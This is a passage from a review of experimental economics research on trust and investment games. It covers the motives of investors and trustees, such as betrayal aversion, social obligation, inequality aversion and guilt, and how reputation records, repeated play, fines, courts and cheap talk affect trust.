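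Di Bartolomeo and Papa make a related point in *The triadic design to identify trust and reciprocity*, an earlier version of their study. If comparing games A and B shows that investors trust their partners, those investors should also say that they expect to gain.

### Do people bring the same preferences to every game?

Cox's algebra assumes that a person ranks pairs of payoffs the same way in games A and B. Referees challenged this assumption, and Cox printed their objections.

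One referee imagined an investor who happily gives the trustee $5 in game B. If she sends $5 in game A and gets nothing back, the payoffs are the same, but she may feel betrayed. An investor who foresees that may send less in game A than she would have given as a gift. Cox replied that this would only make his test too strict, because an investor who fears betrayal needs more confidence in the trustee before she sends anything extra, and investors in game A sent more anyway. His reply supports the conclusion that trust exists, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because fear of betrayal would hide some of the trust.

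An influence in the other direction would be a more serious problem. Brülhart and Usunier suggest that investors may send money partly out of curiosity about what will happen next. In game B nothing happens after the money is sent, so some of the $2.34 difference between the games could reflect curiosity rather than trust.

Another referee doubted that people have fixed preferences over payoffs. People might use a different rule of thumb in each of games A, B and C, for instance one for investments, one for charity and one for sharing a windfall. The difference between two games' averages would then reflect a difference between rules rather than the strength of a motive. The referee proposed using such experiments to catalogue the rules. Cox kept his framework and left the question to later researchers.

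Practical details could also have created part of the gap. Cox ran only two sessions of each game, so a careless remark by the experimenter in one of them would look like an effect of the game. Averages can also differ between sessions of the same experiment. Brülhart and Usunier's investors sent an average of 7.76 francs in one session and 6.44 in another, although both groups played for coins in sealed envelopes. Each investor in the second session faced two trustees instead of one, but Brülhart and Usunier had no ready explanation for the drop.

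These doubts are less serious for investors than for trustees. Investors in Arizona, on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific all sent more when the trustee could return money, so a chance event in one session cannot explain the difference. Ashraf and colleagues found the same pattern when the same people played both games. Even if people follow a separate rule for each game, the rule for game A would have to include some thought of getting money back, which is close to what Cox means by trust.

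For trustees, the estimate of reciprocity depends on how much people give in game C, which is the least stable number in these experiments. Trustees in game C receive money for no stated reason, are paired with a stranger who received less, and have no familiar custom to follow. They gave away 12% of the money in Arizona and 29% on Mechanical Turk, and when they could give only half or nothing, a third gave half. The second referee's account predicts this kind of instability. Trustees in game A, who know that someone took a chance on them, returned similar shares in both settings.

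## What moves investors and trustees?

Cox's three games show that people send less when the trustee cannot return any money, but the games don't show why investors send money when he can. An investor may be betting on a stranger's honesty, or she may feel that keeping her money would insult him. A trustee who returns money may want equal payoffs, feel that he owes the investor something, or dislike letting her down. To tell these motives apart, researchers have asked players what they expect, measured how they feel about risk, and replaced the trustee with a lottery.

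### What an investor has to believe

Suppose that a fraction p of trustees equalise the payoffs and the rest keep everything. In the $10 game, a trustee equalises by returning 2x, which leaves both players with 10 + x. An investor who meets a selfish trustee ends with 10 − x. Her average payoff is therefore

p(10 + x) + (1 − p)(10 − x) = 10 + (2p − 1)x.

An investor who cares only about her average earnings sends all ten dollars if p is above one half and nothing if p is below one half, because each dollar she sends has the same average return.

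In Minnesota, only 7 of 32 investors sent either everything or nothing. A dislike of risk could explain why the others sent amounts in between. If an investor's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her payoff, so that each extra dollar matters less to her, her best choice is to send 10(2p − 1) dollars. That is $2 when p is 0.6 and $5 when p is 0.75. The calculation treats the $10 as all the money she has, which makes her very cautious. But if sending is a bet, investors who expect more back or mind risk less should send more.

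Ashraf et al. tested both predictions with 359 students in Boston, Moscow and Cape Town. Each investor had 100 units of money, worth $100 in Boston, but the experimenters paid only a few randomly chosen players. Investors said how much they expected to get back, chose between sure sums and a 50% chance of 300 units, and played a dictator game, much like Cox's game B, in which the experimenter tripled their gifts.

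Investors' expectations predicted well how much they sent. Country, gender, attitude to risk and other personal traits together explained 15% of the variation in the amounts sent. Adding the share of the tripled money an investor expected back raised this to 58%, and adding her gift in the dictator game raised it to 62%. An investor who expected a share 10 percentage points higher sent about 10 units more.

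However, only 36% of the 159 investors who sent something expected to gain, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected to lose. Their expectations were realistic. They expected to get back about 30% of the tripled money, and trustees returned 27%. Only the investors who sent everything were badly wrong, expecting about 150 units back when trustees returned about 100. Ashraf et al. conclude that many people send money knowing that it doesn't pay, because they enjoy trusting others and being kind to them.

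These answers about expectations may exaggerate the role of beliefs. The experimenters did not reward accurate guesses, and an investor who has decided to send money may report a high expected return to justify it. *Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) compared an all-or-nothing investment game with control games that each removed one or more motives. It found that beliefs are a key driver of trust and that other motives matter only when an investor is fairly optimistic. This makes sense for attitudes to risk, at least, because an investor who is sure that the trustee will cheat her has no reason to send money, however much she likes to gamble.

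### Is sending money like gambling?

Measures of people's attitudes to risk have mostly failed to predict who invests. Ashraf et al. found no relationship in any of their analyses. Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson found in 2004 that investors who described themselves as thrill-seekers behaved differently from others, but investors' choices between actual gambles did not predict their behavior.

In an experiment described in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), Daniel Houser, Daniel Schunk and Joachim Winter had some people invest with a human trustee and others with a computer that returned an arbitrary amount. Attitudes to risk predicted how much people invested with the computer but not how much they invested with a person. Laura Schechter found a link between betting and investing in rural Paraguay, but Fetchenhauer and Dunning calculate from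 her data a correlation of only about 0.25.

A weak correlation may partly reflect a poor measure. People often answer questions about gambles inconsistently, and a noisy measure of a trait predicts behaviour less well than the trait itself does. Engelmann and colleagues give this as one reason for using control games. Noise is less likely to explain the comparison with the computer, because the measure that failed to predict behaviour with human trustees did predict it when the partner was a computer.

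### The cost of being cheated

An investor may accept a risk that depends on a dice roll but refuse the same risk when it depends on a person, because being cheated feels worse than being unlucky. Economists call this betrayal aversion. Ashraf et al. found 24 investors who sent less in the investment game than they gave away in the dictator game. This fits the concern of Cox's referee that fear of betrayal could discourage investment.

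In *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Bohnet and Zeckhauser tried to measure the effect with 145 students in Boston. In their game, both players get $10 if the investor declines to trust. If she trusts, the trustee chooses between $15 each and a split that gives him $22 and her $8. They asked investors how likely the equal split would have to be before they would trust, and called this the minimum acceptable probability.

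The experimenters compared each investor's stated minimum with the fraction of trustees in the session who had chosen the fair split. If the fraction was at least as high as the minimum, her own trustee's choice determined the payoffs. If it was lower, both players received $10. An investor could not influence the fraction, so she did best to state her true minimum. Overstating it could make her miss a gamble she wanted, and understating it could force her to take one she didn't want.

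At her minimum, an investor is indifferent between the sure $10 and the gamble. If U is the value she puts on each outcome, this means

minimum = (U(10) − U(8)) / (U(15) − U(8)).

For an investor who cares only about average earnings, the minimum acceptable probability that the trustee reciprocates is 2/7, or about 0.29. If being cheated hurts her as much as losing another b dollars, this minimum rises to (2 + b)/(7 + b).

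Two other groups faced the same payoffs with a lottery in place of the trustee. In one group, the lottery affected only the person deciding. The other group played the risky dictator game, in which the lottery also determined the earnings of a passive second person, who received $22 when the decision-maker got $8. This version controls for generosity and for a dislike of earning less than the other person.

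| Who or what decides the outcome | Average minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, one person's payoff | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Lottery, two people's payoffs | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trustee | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The difference between the odds investors demand from the trustee and from either lottery is statistically significant at the 1% level. An investor who is otherwise indifferent to risk would demand a 0.54 chance of an honest trustee if being cheated felt like losing almost $6 rather than the $2 she actually loses. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that she might instead dislike giving up control to another person. They think she more likely dislikes being betrayed, because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who shirk, which a wish for control would not explain.

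In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues then found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Ernst Fehr's *On the economics and biology of trust* (2009) took betrayal aversion as evidence that trusting someone is more than taking a risk.

Later work has been much less favourable. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, question the measure itself. Investors did not know what fraction of trustees had chosen the fair split, so they faced ambiguity, meaning risk with unknown odds. Bohnet and Zeckhauser argued that this could not affect the answers, but they assumed that people weigh each possible fraction separately, as a perfectly consistent decision-maker would. Most people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Li and colleagues give an example of a person who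 has no aversion to betrayal but still names a higher minimum for the trustee than for the lottery, because she has different guesses about the hidden fraction.

Li and colleagues asked people to bet on three kinds of event: which letter was on a card from an unknown deck, which snack another person would choose, and what a trustee would do. For each event, they found the known odds that a person considered as attractive as the bet. People were averse to unknown odds only for the cards. They were as willing to bet on the trustee as on the other person's choice of snack, so Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion. But these bets may not capture the feeling of being cheated by a trustee, because people could also win money by predicting that he would be selfish.

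Other experiments without this weakness have reached the same conclusion. Houser and colleagues found no difference between decisions that exposed people to betrayal by a person and decisions that depended on a random computer. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two laboratory studies with 841 participants in which the perceived chances of winning were the same in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study found any sign of betrayal aversion, and participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery.

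### Sending money to avoid an insult

If people prefer to bet on a person, they may have a reason to send money that is unrelated to winning. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality* (2025), argue that people trust because they think they ought to. Refusing implies that the other person is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult a stranger that way.

The main evidence comes from a game in which the investor has $5 and can keep it or give it to the trustee. If she gives it, it becomes $20, and the trustee either returns $10 or keeps everything. An investor who cares only about average earnings should give the money if the chance of getting $10 back is above one half, as in the earlier calculation.

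In two experiments, investors put the chance that a trustee would return $10 at 45% and 59% on average. They said they would need a 62% and 75% chance of winning, respectively, to bet $5 on a lottery with the same payoffs. Based on each person's two answers, Dunning and colleagues found that only 30% of investors in each experiment should have sent the money, but 64% and 56% did. The investors were also too pessimistic, since 79% and 90% of trustees returned the $10.

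This comparison relies on the probabilities people report, which may differ from what they believe. Fetchenhauer and Dunning therefore told investors their chance of meeting a trustworthy partner. They first collected decisions from 77 trustees at Cornell University and divided them into groups, so that they could truthfully tell some investors the chance was 46% and others that it was 80%. Each investor also decided whether to bet $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn with the same odds.

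| Chance of getting $10 | Gave $5 to the trustee | Bet $5 on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

With a 46% chance of success, investing the $5 returns $4.60 on average, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should keep it. Most people refused to bet on the urn, but most gave their money to the trustee. Better odds had a large effect on betting and a smaller one on trust. The rise in trust from 54% to 70% was not statistically significant, but 75 investors are too few to rule out that odds matter for trust too.

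People tend to treat all unknown odds as if they were close to fifty-fifty, and Li and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger for trustees than for cards. It could produce a similar pattern by making investors more willing to rely on people when the true odds are poor and less willing when they are good. But the Cornell investors knew the odds, so this explanation works only if people also discount odds that an experimenter has told them.

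Dunning and colleagues tested the insult explanation more directly by having the trustee either decide whether to return the money or flip a coin. With the coin, an investor who kept her money implied nothing about the trustee's character. The share of investors who sent money fell from 67% to 44% in this version, although the coin gave slightly better odds than investors expected from the trustee. Investors also said that keeping the money was less rude when a coin decided. Betrayal aversion predicts that more investors would send money in the coin version, because a coin cannot betray them.

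Investors who expected to feel tense or guilty about keeping the $5 were more likely to send it. This difference in feeling explained 13% of the variation in decisions, compared with 9% for the expected chance of repayment, 6% for pleasant feelings about giving and 0.3% for tolerance of risk. Of those who sent money, 41% said they did not want to or were ambivalent, but only 18% had similar doubts about whether they should. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and people may adjust their reported feelings to fit their decisions.

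Fetchenhauer and Dunning reconcile this account with the high minimum that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found by suggesting that the two methods put people in different positions. Someone who names the odds she would accept can avoid a risky partner without rejecting anybody, while someone who already has a partner must say yes or no to him. In another of their experiments, over 60% of investors sent money when they already had a partner, but only about 35% did when the experimenters would assign one only after they agreed to send.

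The games also differ in what the trustee gets if the investor sends nothing, which is $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and nothing in the $5 game. People may therefore send money in the $5 game because keeping it looks selfish. But Dunning and colleagues report that giving the trustee the same starting sum as the investor did not reduce sending, which counts against this explanation.

Dunning and colleagues compared an investment game with a version that had the same payoffs but made both players choose at once, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In two experiments, 63% and 56% of students sent money in the investment game, while 31% and 36% cooperated in the simultaneous version. Students were only slightly more pessimistic about their partners there. Other people, asked what the games resembled, compared the simultaneous version to poker or chess and the investment game to doing someone a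 favour.

The respect account fits the all-or-nothing game better than the original game. Keeping the $5 is a clear refusal, but an investor with $10 can send any amount, and it is unclear how much is enough to avoid an insult. Sending $1 might be worse than sending nothing. The stakes are also low. When Dunning and colleagues asked investors why they had sent the money, the most common answer was that it was only $5. The same people had refused to bet $5 on a lottery, so the small sum cannot explain why they treated the two choices differently. But it may explain why they were willing to be polite, since few people would risk their savings at poor odds to spare a stranger's feelings.

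### A trustee who dislikes inequality

In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike unequal payoffs, especially when they are behind. A person's satisfaction is

own payoff − α × (how far behind he is) − β × (how far ahead he is),

where β is at most as large as α. A trustee who has received 3x is ahead by

(10 + 3x − y) − (10 − x + y) = 4x − 2y.

Returning a dollar costs the trustee a dollar and reduces his lead over the investor by two, because he loses one and the investor gains one. The smaller lead is worth 2β to him, so he returns money if β is above one half. He continues until the lead is gone, at y = 2x, since another dollar would put him behind. If β is below one half, he returns nothing. An investor who sends $10 therefore gets back either $20 or $0.

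Fehr and Schmidt assumed, based on other games, that about 40% of people have a β of 0.6. The average return would then be 0.8x, or 27% of the tripled money, close to the 30% in the first Minnesota treatment. In that case p would be 0.4, which is too low for investors to make money on average.

The model is worse at predicting what individual trustees do. Many return exactly what the investor sent, which was the most common choice in Nairobi and one of the two most common in the six-country study. In the basic game, the model allows this choice only when β is exactly one half, and then only because the trustee doesn't care how much he returns.

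Ashraf et al. tested the model on people whose taste for equality they had already measured. In their game, the trustee started with no money, so a trustee who wants equal payoffs should return nothing unless the investor sends more than a quarter of her money, and half of the tripled sum if she sends it all. Trustees who had split the money equally in a dictator game returned more than the model predicts after small transfers and less after large ones, so they seemed to follow a less exact rule than it assumes.

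Comparing all-or-nothing games raises another difficulty. Whatever the stakes, each dollar the trustee returns reduces his lead by two dollars, as long as he doesn't fall behind. The critical value of β is therefore one half in each game, so similar groups should return money equally often.

| Game | If the trustee keeps the money | If he returns it | Trustees who returned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and Deck | $20 for him, $0 for her | $12.50 and $7.50 | 24% |
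| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | $22 and $8 | $15 and $15 | 29% |
| Fetchenhauer and Dunning | $20 and $0 | $10 and $10 | 62% |

All three groups consisted mostly or entirely of American university students. The groups may still have differed, and the procedures did, but the model can hardly explain returns that range from a quarter to well over half. Trustees in the first game could not reach equality, those in the second could keep the money knowing that the investor still had $8, and those in the last could give equal shares to an investor who would otherwise have had nothing. A trustee may care whether the investor is left with nothing, or whether a fair split is available, as well as how much more he has than the investor.

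### Repaying kindness and avoiding guilt

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a trustee treats $30 from a generous investor the same as $30 from a coin toss. Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 1993 in which people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it in 2004 to games in which players take turns. In Rabin's model and its extension, a person's kindness depends on what she meant to give compared with what she could have given.

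Suppose the trustee thinks the investor expects only her own money back, a third of the tripled sum. If she sends $10, she means him to gain $20. By sending other amounts, she could have meant him to gain anything from nothing to $20. The midpoint, $10, is the standard of fair treatment, and her kindness is the gain she intends for him minus that standard, 20 − 10 = $10. If she sends $2, she means him to gain $4, so her kindness is 4 − 10 = −$6. He regards the small transfer as unkind and returns nothing.

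If he thinks that she expects him to return two thirds for an equal split, then her $10 was meant to bring him only $10. The midpoint is $5, so her kindness falls to $5. He has less reason to repay her, because she was looking after herself. This simplified calculation assumes that she expects the same share back whatever she sends. Real trustees also don't follow the midpoint closely. In the first Minnesota treatment, investors who sent $5, a neutral act by this standard, got back $7.17 on average.

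Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that people dislike letting others down, which economists call guilt aversion. If the trustee believes that the investor expects E back, his satisfaction is

10 + 3x − y − g × (E − y) when he returns less than E,

where g measures how guilty he feels about each missing dollar. If g is above 1, he returns exactly E. In this model, a high expectation makes him return more, whereas Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts that he will return less.

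| Situation | Dislike of inequality | Repaying kindness | Avoiding guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, not the investor, made the trustee rich | Returns as much as before | Returns nothing | Returns what he thinks she expects |
| He learns that she expected a large return | No change | Returns less | Returns more |
| She sent only $2 | Returns $4 if β is above one half | Returns nothing | Returns what he thinks she expects |
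| He started poorer than she did | Returns less | Little change | Depends on what she expects |

The first row covers Cox's game C. His trustees returned less in it than in the investment game, which economists have usually taken as evidence of reciprocity. Guilt can produce the same gap, because an investor who chose to send $10 probably hopes to get something back, while someone who had no choice may expect nothing. Charness and Shmidov's 2014 survey, *Trust and Reciprocity*, lists guilt aversion with altruism and inequality aversion as social preferences and discusses reciprocity separately, but Cox's games do not distinguish guilt aversion from reciprocity.

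Ashraf et al. found little sign of reciprocity. Trustees returned a share of the tripled money that was about 15 percentage points higher after the largest transfers than after very small ones. This could reflect repayment or a dislike of inequality, since a trustee who dislikes inequality would also return a larger share after a large transfer. When Ashraf et al. controlled for how each trustee had split the money in an ordinary dictator game, the effect of the amount received almost disappeared. Trustees who had split the money equally in that game also returned about 15 points more than those who had kept it all.

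These trustees decided in advance how much they would return for every possible transfer. Someone who fills in ten answers on a form may feel less gratitude than someone who has just received the money, so the method may understate reciprocity.

To study guilt aversion, researchers often ask trustees what they think the investor expects and compare the answers with how much the trustees return. A correlation between the two is weak evidence of guilt, because generous people may assume that others expect generosity. In a cleaner test, researchers tell trustees what their investors actually expect. Charness and Dufwenberg instead let players send messages, because a promise raises the other player's expectations.

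### Can one motive explain both roles?

A dislike of inequality makes investing harder to explain. An investor who meets a fair trustee gains x. If he keeps everything, she loses x and ends up 4x behind, so she sends money only if

p > (1 + 4α) / (2 + 4α).

An investor who dislikes ending up with less than the trustee, with a weight α of 0.5 on that dislike, will send money only if at least three quarters of trustees are fair. With an α of 1, she needs five sixths to be fair. She would send nothing in Cox's game B, where trustees cannot return money and any gift leaves her behind, but most investors in that game sent something.

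Reciprocity also doesn't explain those gifts, because the passive trustee has done nothing kind and never will. In the ordinary game, reciprocity can give an investor a reason to send money if she wants to be kind to someone she expects to be kind in return. But many of those who sent money in the three-country study expected to lose by it, so this explanation doesn't fit them.

Simple generosity explains the gifts in both of Cox's controls, but it does not easily explain other results. Dunning and colleagues found that people were no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win paid $10 to a second person as well as to them than when only they could win. People may be generous with small gifts but not when the only way to give is to risk everything, as Cox and Deck's results also suggest.

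Guilt and obligation fit the widest range of results. An investor who keeps her money may feel that she has insulted the trustee, and a trustee who keeps his may feel that he has let the investor down. These feelings differ slightly and seem to depend on observers to different degrees. When Dunning and colleagues made decisions completely private, investors sent money as often as before, but trustees returned it less often. A trustee's sense of obligation may depend partly on being observed, as Cox and Deck also concluded.

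The equal split is the hardest choice to interpret. A trustee who holds $40 and returns $20 may dislike inequality, may be repaying an investor who risked all her money, or may think the investor expects half. An investor who sends $5 may be making a cautious bet or doing what she considers polite. Asking her how much she expects back helps only if she answers honestly and before she decides.

People may also learn a sense of obligation to strangers from the society they live in. Dunning and colleagues cite an experiment in Austria in which children could give a bag of toys to another child, who would receive four bags and could return two. About 70% of ten-year-olds handed over the bag, compared with 27% of kindergarteners. Dunning and colleagues suggest that communities teach such norms because everyone gains when people follow them, even if an individual investor expects to lose.

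Results from one society may not apply in another. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (2025), note that more than 68% of the studies in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis used samples from North America or Europe, which have 17% of the world's population. They argue that the trust game measures only the trust that people extend to strangers without any safeguard. People in many societies rely instead on lasting ties with those they know, so they may look distrustful in the game although they trust their own circle a great deal.

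Ashraf et al. found little difference in average behaviour between their three countries but a large one within South Africa, where white investors sent 52 units and nonwhite investors sent 33. The gap was about 28 units after controlling for other personal traits, and 14 after also controlling for what investors expected back and how generous they were in the dictator game. Ashraf et al. connect the remaining gap to discrimination, since survey research in the United States has found less trust among groups that have suffered from it.

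## How much do contracts, records and messages add?

People who lend money or pay in advance have usually dealt with the other person before, can find out how he treated others, hold a contract, or have at least talked to him. The anonymous one-shot game removes all of this, and on average investors still send about half their money and get back a little over a third of the multiplied sum. Experimenters have since put these protections back, usually one at a time, and compared the results with an anonymous version that similar people played under similar rules. The comparison within each experiment matters because the anonymous versions differ a good deal between experiments.

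### Records of past behaviour

A record gives a selfish trustee a reason to return money, since later investors can avoid him if he keeps it. Charness, Du and Yang (2011), in *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game*, tested such a record and a less obvious one that shows only whether a person has been willing to invest in others.

The 160 players were students in Shanghai, who played 36 rounds in groups of ten. In each round the computer paired them anonymously and at random, and each player had an even chance of being the investor or the trustee. The investor either kept her money or sent it to the trustee, who then either kept everything or made a fixed repayment. To break even, investors needed trustees to repay seven times out of nine. Some groups had no records. In others, the investor could look up how often her partner had repaid as a trustee, or how often he had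 invested as an investor.

| | No record | Record of repaying | Record of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who sent money | 24% | 54% | 54% |
| Trustees who repaid | 24% | 66% | 28% |
| Pairs in which both happened | 6% | 36% | 15% |

Either record more than doubled investment, and every group with a record invested more than any group without one. The record of repaying also nearly tripled repayment. Investors opened the records about 70% of the time and acted on what they saw. They sent money to 95% of the trustees who had repaid more than nine times in ten, and to 13% of those who had repaid four times in ten or less.

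The effect of the record of investing is harder to explain, because trustees in groups with this record repaid hardly more often than trustees without records, so investors typically lost money on an investment. They got it back when the roles changed, because other players invested 78% of the time in someone who had nearly always invested and 23% of the time in someone who seldom had. Players who invested more often earned more overall.

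Early in a session, players may have taken willingness to invest as a sign of honesty. In the second half it no longer correlated significantly with repaying, yet players kept rewarding it. Charness and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity gradually took over, with people helping those who had helped others.

The 24% in the groups without records is low compared with Cox and Deck's all-or-nothing game, which people played once and in which 57% of investors sent their money. The break-even point in Shanghai was high, and players also had many rounds in which to be disappointed. Without records, trustees repaid 33% of the time in the first six rounds and 24% over the whole session. Records therefore work partly by stopping cooperation from falling, and a comparison of first rounds would show a smaller gap.

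Records also help outside the laboratory. Paul Resnick and his colleagues had an established eBay dealer sell goods both under his usual identity and under new ones with no history, and he did better under his usual identity.

### Playing with the same partner again

A trustee who deals repeatedly with the same investor has future investments to protect, if another round is likely enough. In a ten-round experiment by Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck, some players kept the same partner, some changed partners but could see how each trustee had behaved, and some changed partners without this information. Trustees were most trustworthy with a fixed partner, slightly less so with a public record, and much less so with neither. Gary Bolton and his colleagues found the same order in an experiment modeled on an online market, where ratings helped but fixed pairs of buyers and sellers did better still.

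A public record may do worse than a fixed partner. With a fixed partner, the investor a trustee cheats is the one who decides whether to invest in him next time. With a record, cheating hurts the trustee only if the next investor, a stranger, looks it up and cares. The Shanghai investors made three in ten of their decisions without seeing the record.

*Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game* measures how investors react to a partner they meet again. For each of 404 groups and conditions, its authors compared the average investment in the first round with that in the last and divided the difference by the spread of individual choices. They then asked what predicts the change. In their simplest model, for partners about whom investors had heard nothing, it is

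change = −1.15 + 2.72 × share returned.

An investor whose partner returns nothing ends up investing 1.15 standard deviations less than she did at the start. If he returns half of the multiplied money, she ends up investing 0.2 standard deviations more, and if he returns two thirds, almost 0.7 more. The change is zero when he returns about 42%, which is between the break-even shares for tripled money (one third) and doubled money (one half). Investors therefore raise their stakes roughly when investing has been profitable.

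The number of rounds, whether the partner had an endowment, and the investor's age, sex and continent had no significant effect. Investors cut their investments more over time with a real person than with a program, probably because real pairs often stop cooperating when the end is near. When experimenters had described the partner as immoral or untrustworthy, investors responded to what he returned only about a third as strongly as they did with a neutral partner.

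In many of these studies the experimenter programmed how much the partner returned, so it is fairly safe to say that the returns caused the change. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers could get usable data from only 83 of the 148 articles that qualified, and one of their two checks suggested that studies with weak results may be missing.

### Threatening a fine

With records and repetition, the investor can punish a trustee only by no longer investing. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, gave her the option of a fine. Each pair played the usual game once, with 10 units of money for each player. The investor also stated how much she wanted back. In one condition, that was all she could do. In the other, she could also choose to announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units if he returned less than she had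 asked for, at no cost to herself.

| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Units sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Share returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up with less than investors who had no fine available, and less than if they had kept their 10 units. Investors who could have threatened it but chose not to ended up with the most. When Fehr and Rockenbach compared investors who had sent and asked for the same amounts, the threat still lowered the amount returned by about 4.6 units.

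The fine was too small to make a selfish trustee return what investors asked for. He will return up to 4 units to avoid losing 4, but the investors who threatened the fine asked for about two thirds of the tripled money, or roughly 14 units, so he does better to keep everything and pay the fine. Investors can therefore gain little from selfish trustees by threatening a fine of this size, and the threat seems to have made other trustees less willing to return money.

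Trustees returned the least when investors threatened a fine and demanded more than two thirds of the tripled money, which would have left the investor richer than the trustee. These investors got back 22%, and almost half of their trustees returned nothing. Investors who made equally high demands but chose not to threaten the fine got back 60%. When demands were more modest, investors got back 35% with the threat and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

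The investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so the two columns on the right compare different kinds of people as well as different treatment. A trustee may have taken an investor's decision not to threaten as a sign of good character. It is fairer to compare all 45 pairs with the fine available to the 24 without it. Those 45 investors sent 7.4 units, got back 36% and finished with 10.7. The option to punish left investors slightly worse off on average, but this effect is much smaller than the difference between the two columns.

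Fehr and Rockenbach then showed 50 new investors how trustees had responded to the fine, and 34 still threatened to use it, so ignorance of its effects doesn't explain its popularity. Fehr and Rockenbach think many people want to make cheats suffer even when doing so costs them money, which is the punishing side of strong reciprocity.

### Courts that work some of the time

A court that enforces contracts unreliably can have a similar effect by changing how much honest and dishonest people earn. In the example from the first section, the trustee promises to return $15 of $30, and a trial costs the loser $5. If the court enforces the contract 70% of the time, the investor invests her $10 whoever her partner is. An honest trustee finishes with $25, while a cheat averages $40 − 0.7 × $20 = $26, so cheating pays slightly better.

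If the court enforces only 30% of contracts, the investor gets back $4.50 on average from a cheat, so she invests only in people she believes to be honest. If she can judge this reasonably well, honest trustees earn $25 and most cheats are left with their $10. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet and colleagues model people whose preferences adapt over time to whatever earns more. The model predicts that trustees keep their contracts when enforcement is strong or weak and break them when it is moderate, and behaviour in their laboratory fitted this prediction. The argument depends on investors having some way to recognise honesty, because otherwise weak courts just discourage investment.

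Who makes the rule also seems to matter. The review *Trust and the Law* (2022) concludes that rules imposed by an experimenter or a single player tend to reduce trust, while rules that the players adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. This fits the Fehr and Rockenbach result, in which one player imposed the fine on the other for her own benefit.

Enforcement can also make people less cooperative once it ends, since they may have cooperated only because of it and assume others did too. In a web experiment that imitated an online market, Kuwabara found that contracts and repeated dealings weakened people's trust in strangers in general, but ratings could strengthen it. People who recalled their own eBay scores also became more trusting and trustworthy. Kuwabara's explanation is that a rating comes from many people, so a good one suggests that people in general are decent.

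### Do trust and enforcement need each other?

If contracts simply replaced trust, trust would matter most where enforcement is weakest. Bartling and colleagues found the reverse over much of the range. They used a labour market instead of the investment game, but the structure is close. An investor hires a trustee by offering a wage, and he then chooses how much effort to make, from 1 to 9. Each extra unit of effort is worth 9 points to her on average and costs him between 1 and 3. Markets of seven investors and ten trustees ran for 15 rounds, with three degrees of enforcement:

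- **Weak:** the investor can pay less than she promised, and everyone gets a new identification number each round.
- **Medium:** she must pay the promised wage, but numbers still change.
- **Strong:** she must pay, and numbers stay fixed, so she can rehire a trustee who did well and avoid one who did badly.

No contract bound the trustee in any of these. The "strong" version adds repetition and private memory but gives courts no more power than the medium one does.

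Bartling and colleagues varied trust separately. Before the first round, they showed investors real results from an earlier market where trustees either had or had not responded to high wages with high effort. Trustees did not see these results, so any difference between the two conditions began with investors' beliefs.

| Enforcement | Average wage, low trust | Average wage, high trust | Average effort, low trust | Average effort, high trust |
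|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8.5 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 16.5 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Strong | 17.7 | 43.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Under weak enforcement, optimism did not help. Investors promised generous wages but paid them in only about one trade in eight, and trustees soon stopped believing the promises. When wages became binding, optimistic investors paid more and trustees worked harder, but the advantage faded over the 15 rounds. Some trustees repaid a high wage with effort while others did the minimum, and investors slowly learned that high wages lost them money.

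Fixed identification numbers let optimistic investors give high wages to trustees who had earned them instead of gambling on strangers. These investors offered about 41 points to a trustee they did not know and about 50 to one they returned to, and a poor result made them 28 percentage points more likely to drop a trustee. Of the trustees who received a high wage, 88% chose an effort of 6 or more. Pessimistic investors had the same opportunity, but they started by offering 13 points, a wage at which nearly all trustees do little, so they never found out who would have repaid a higher one.

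Going from weak to strong enforcement therefore raised effort by 0.8 with low trust and by 2.9 with high trust. In a fourth treatment, every investor could see every trustee's results. Effort with low trust was as high there as it had been with high trust and private memory, so a good enough public record can substitute for high trust. Bartling and colleagues ran this treatment in 2023 and the others in 2011 and 2012, so the students may have differed as well as the rules.

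Under strong enforcement, total earnings were higher with trust, but trustees took more than the whole increase. The averages in the table imply that optimistic investors made about 16 points per trade and pessimistic ones about 22, so an individual investor had no strong reason to regret being cautious.

### Talk that binds nobody

Martin Dufwenberg and Gary Charness found in 2006 that a single message from the trustee raises both investment and repayment, even though a selfish trustee would promise anything and a selfish investor should therefore ignore the message. A message from the investor changes neither. In *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2011), Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren let both players talk.

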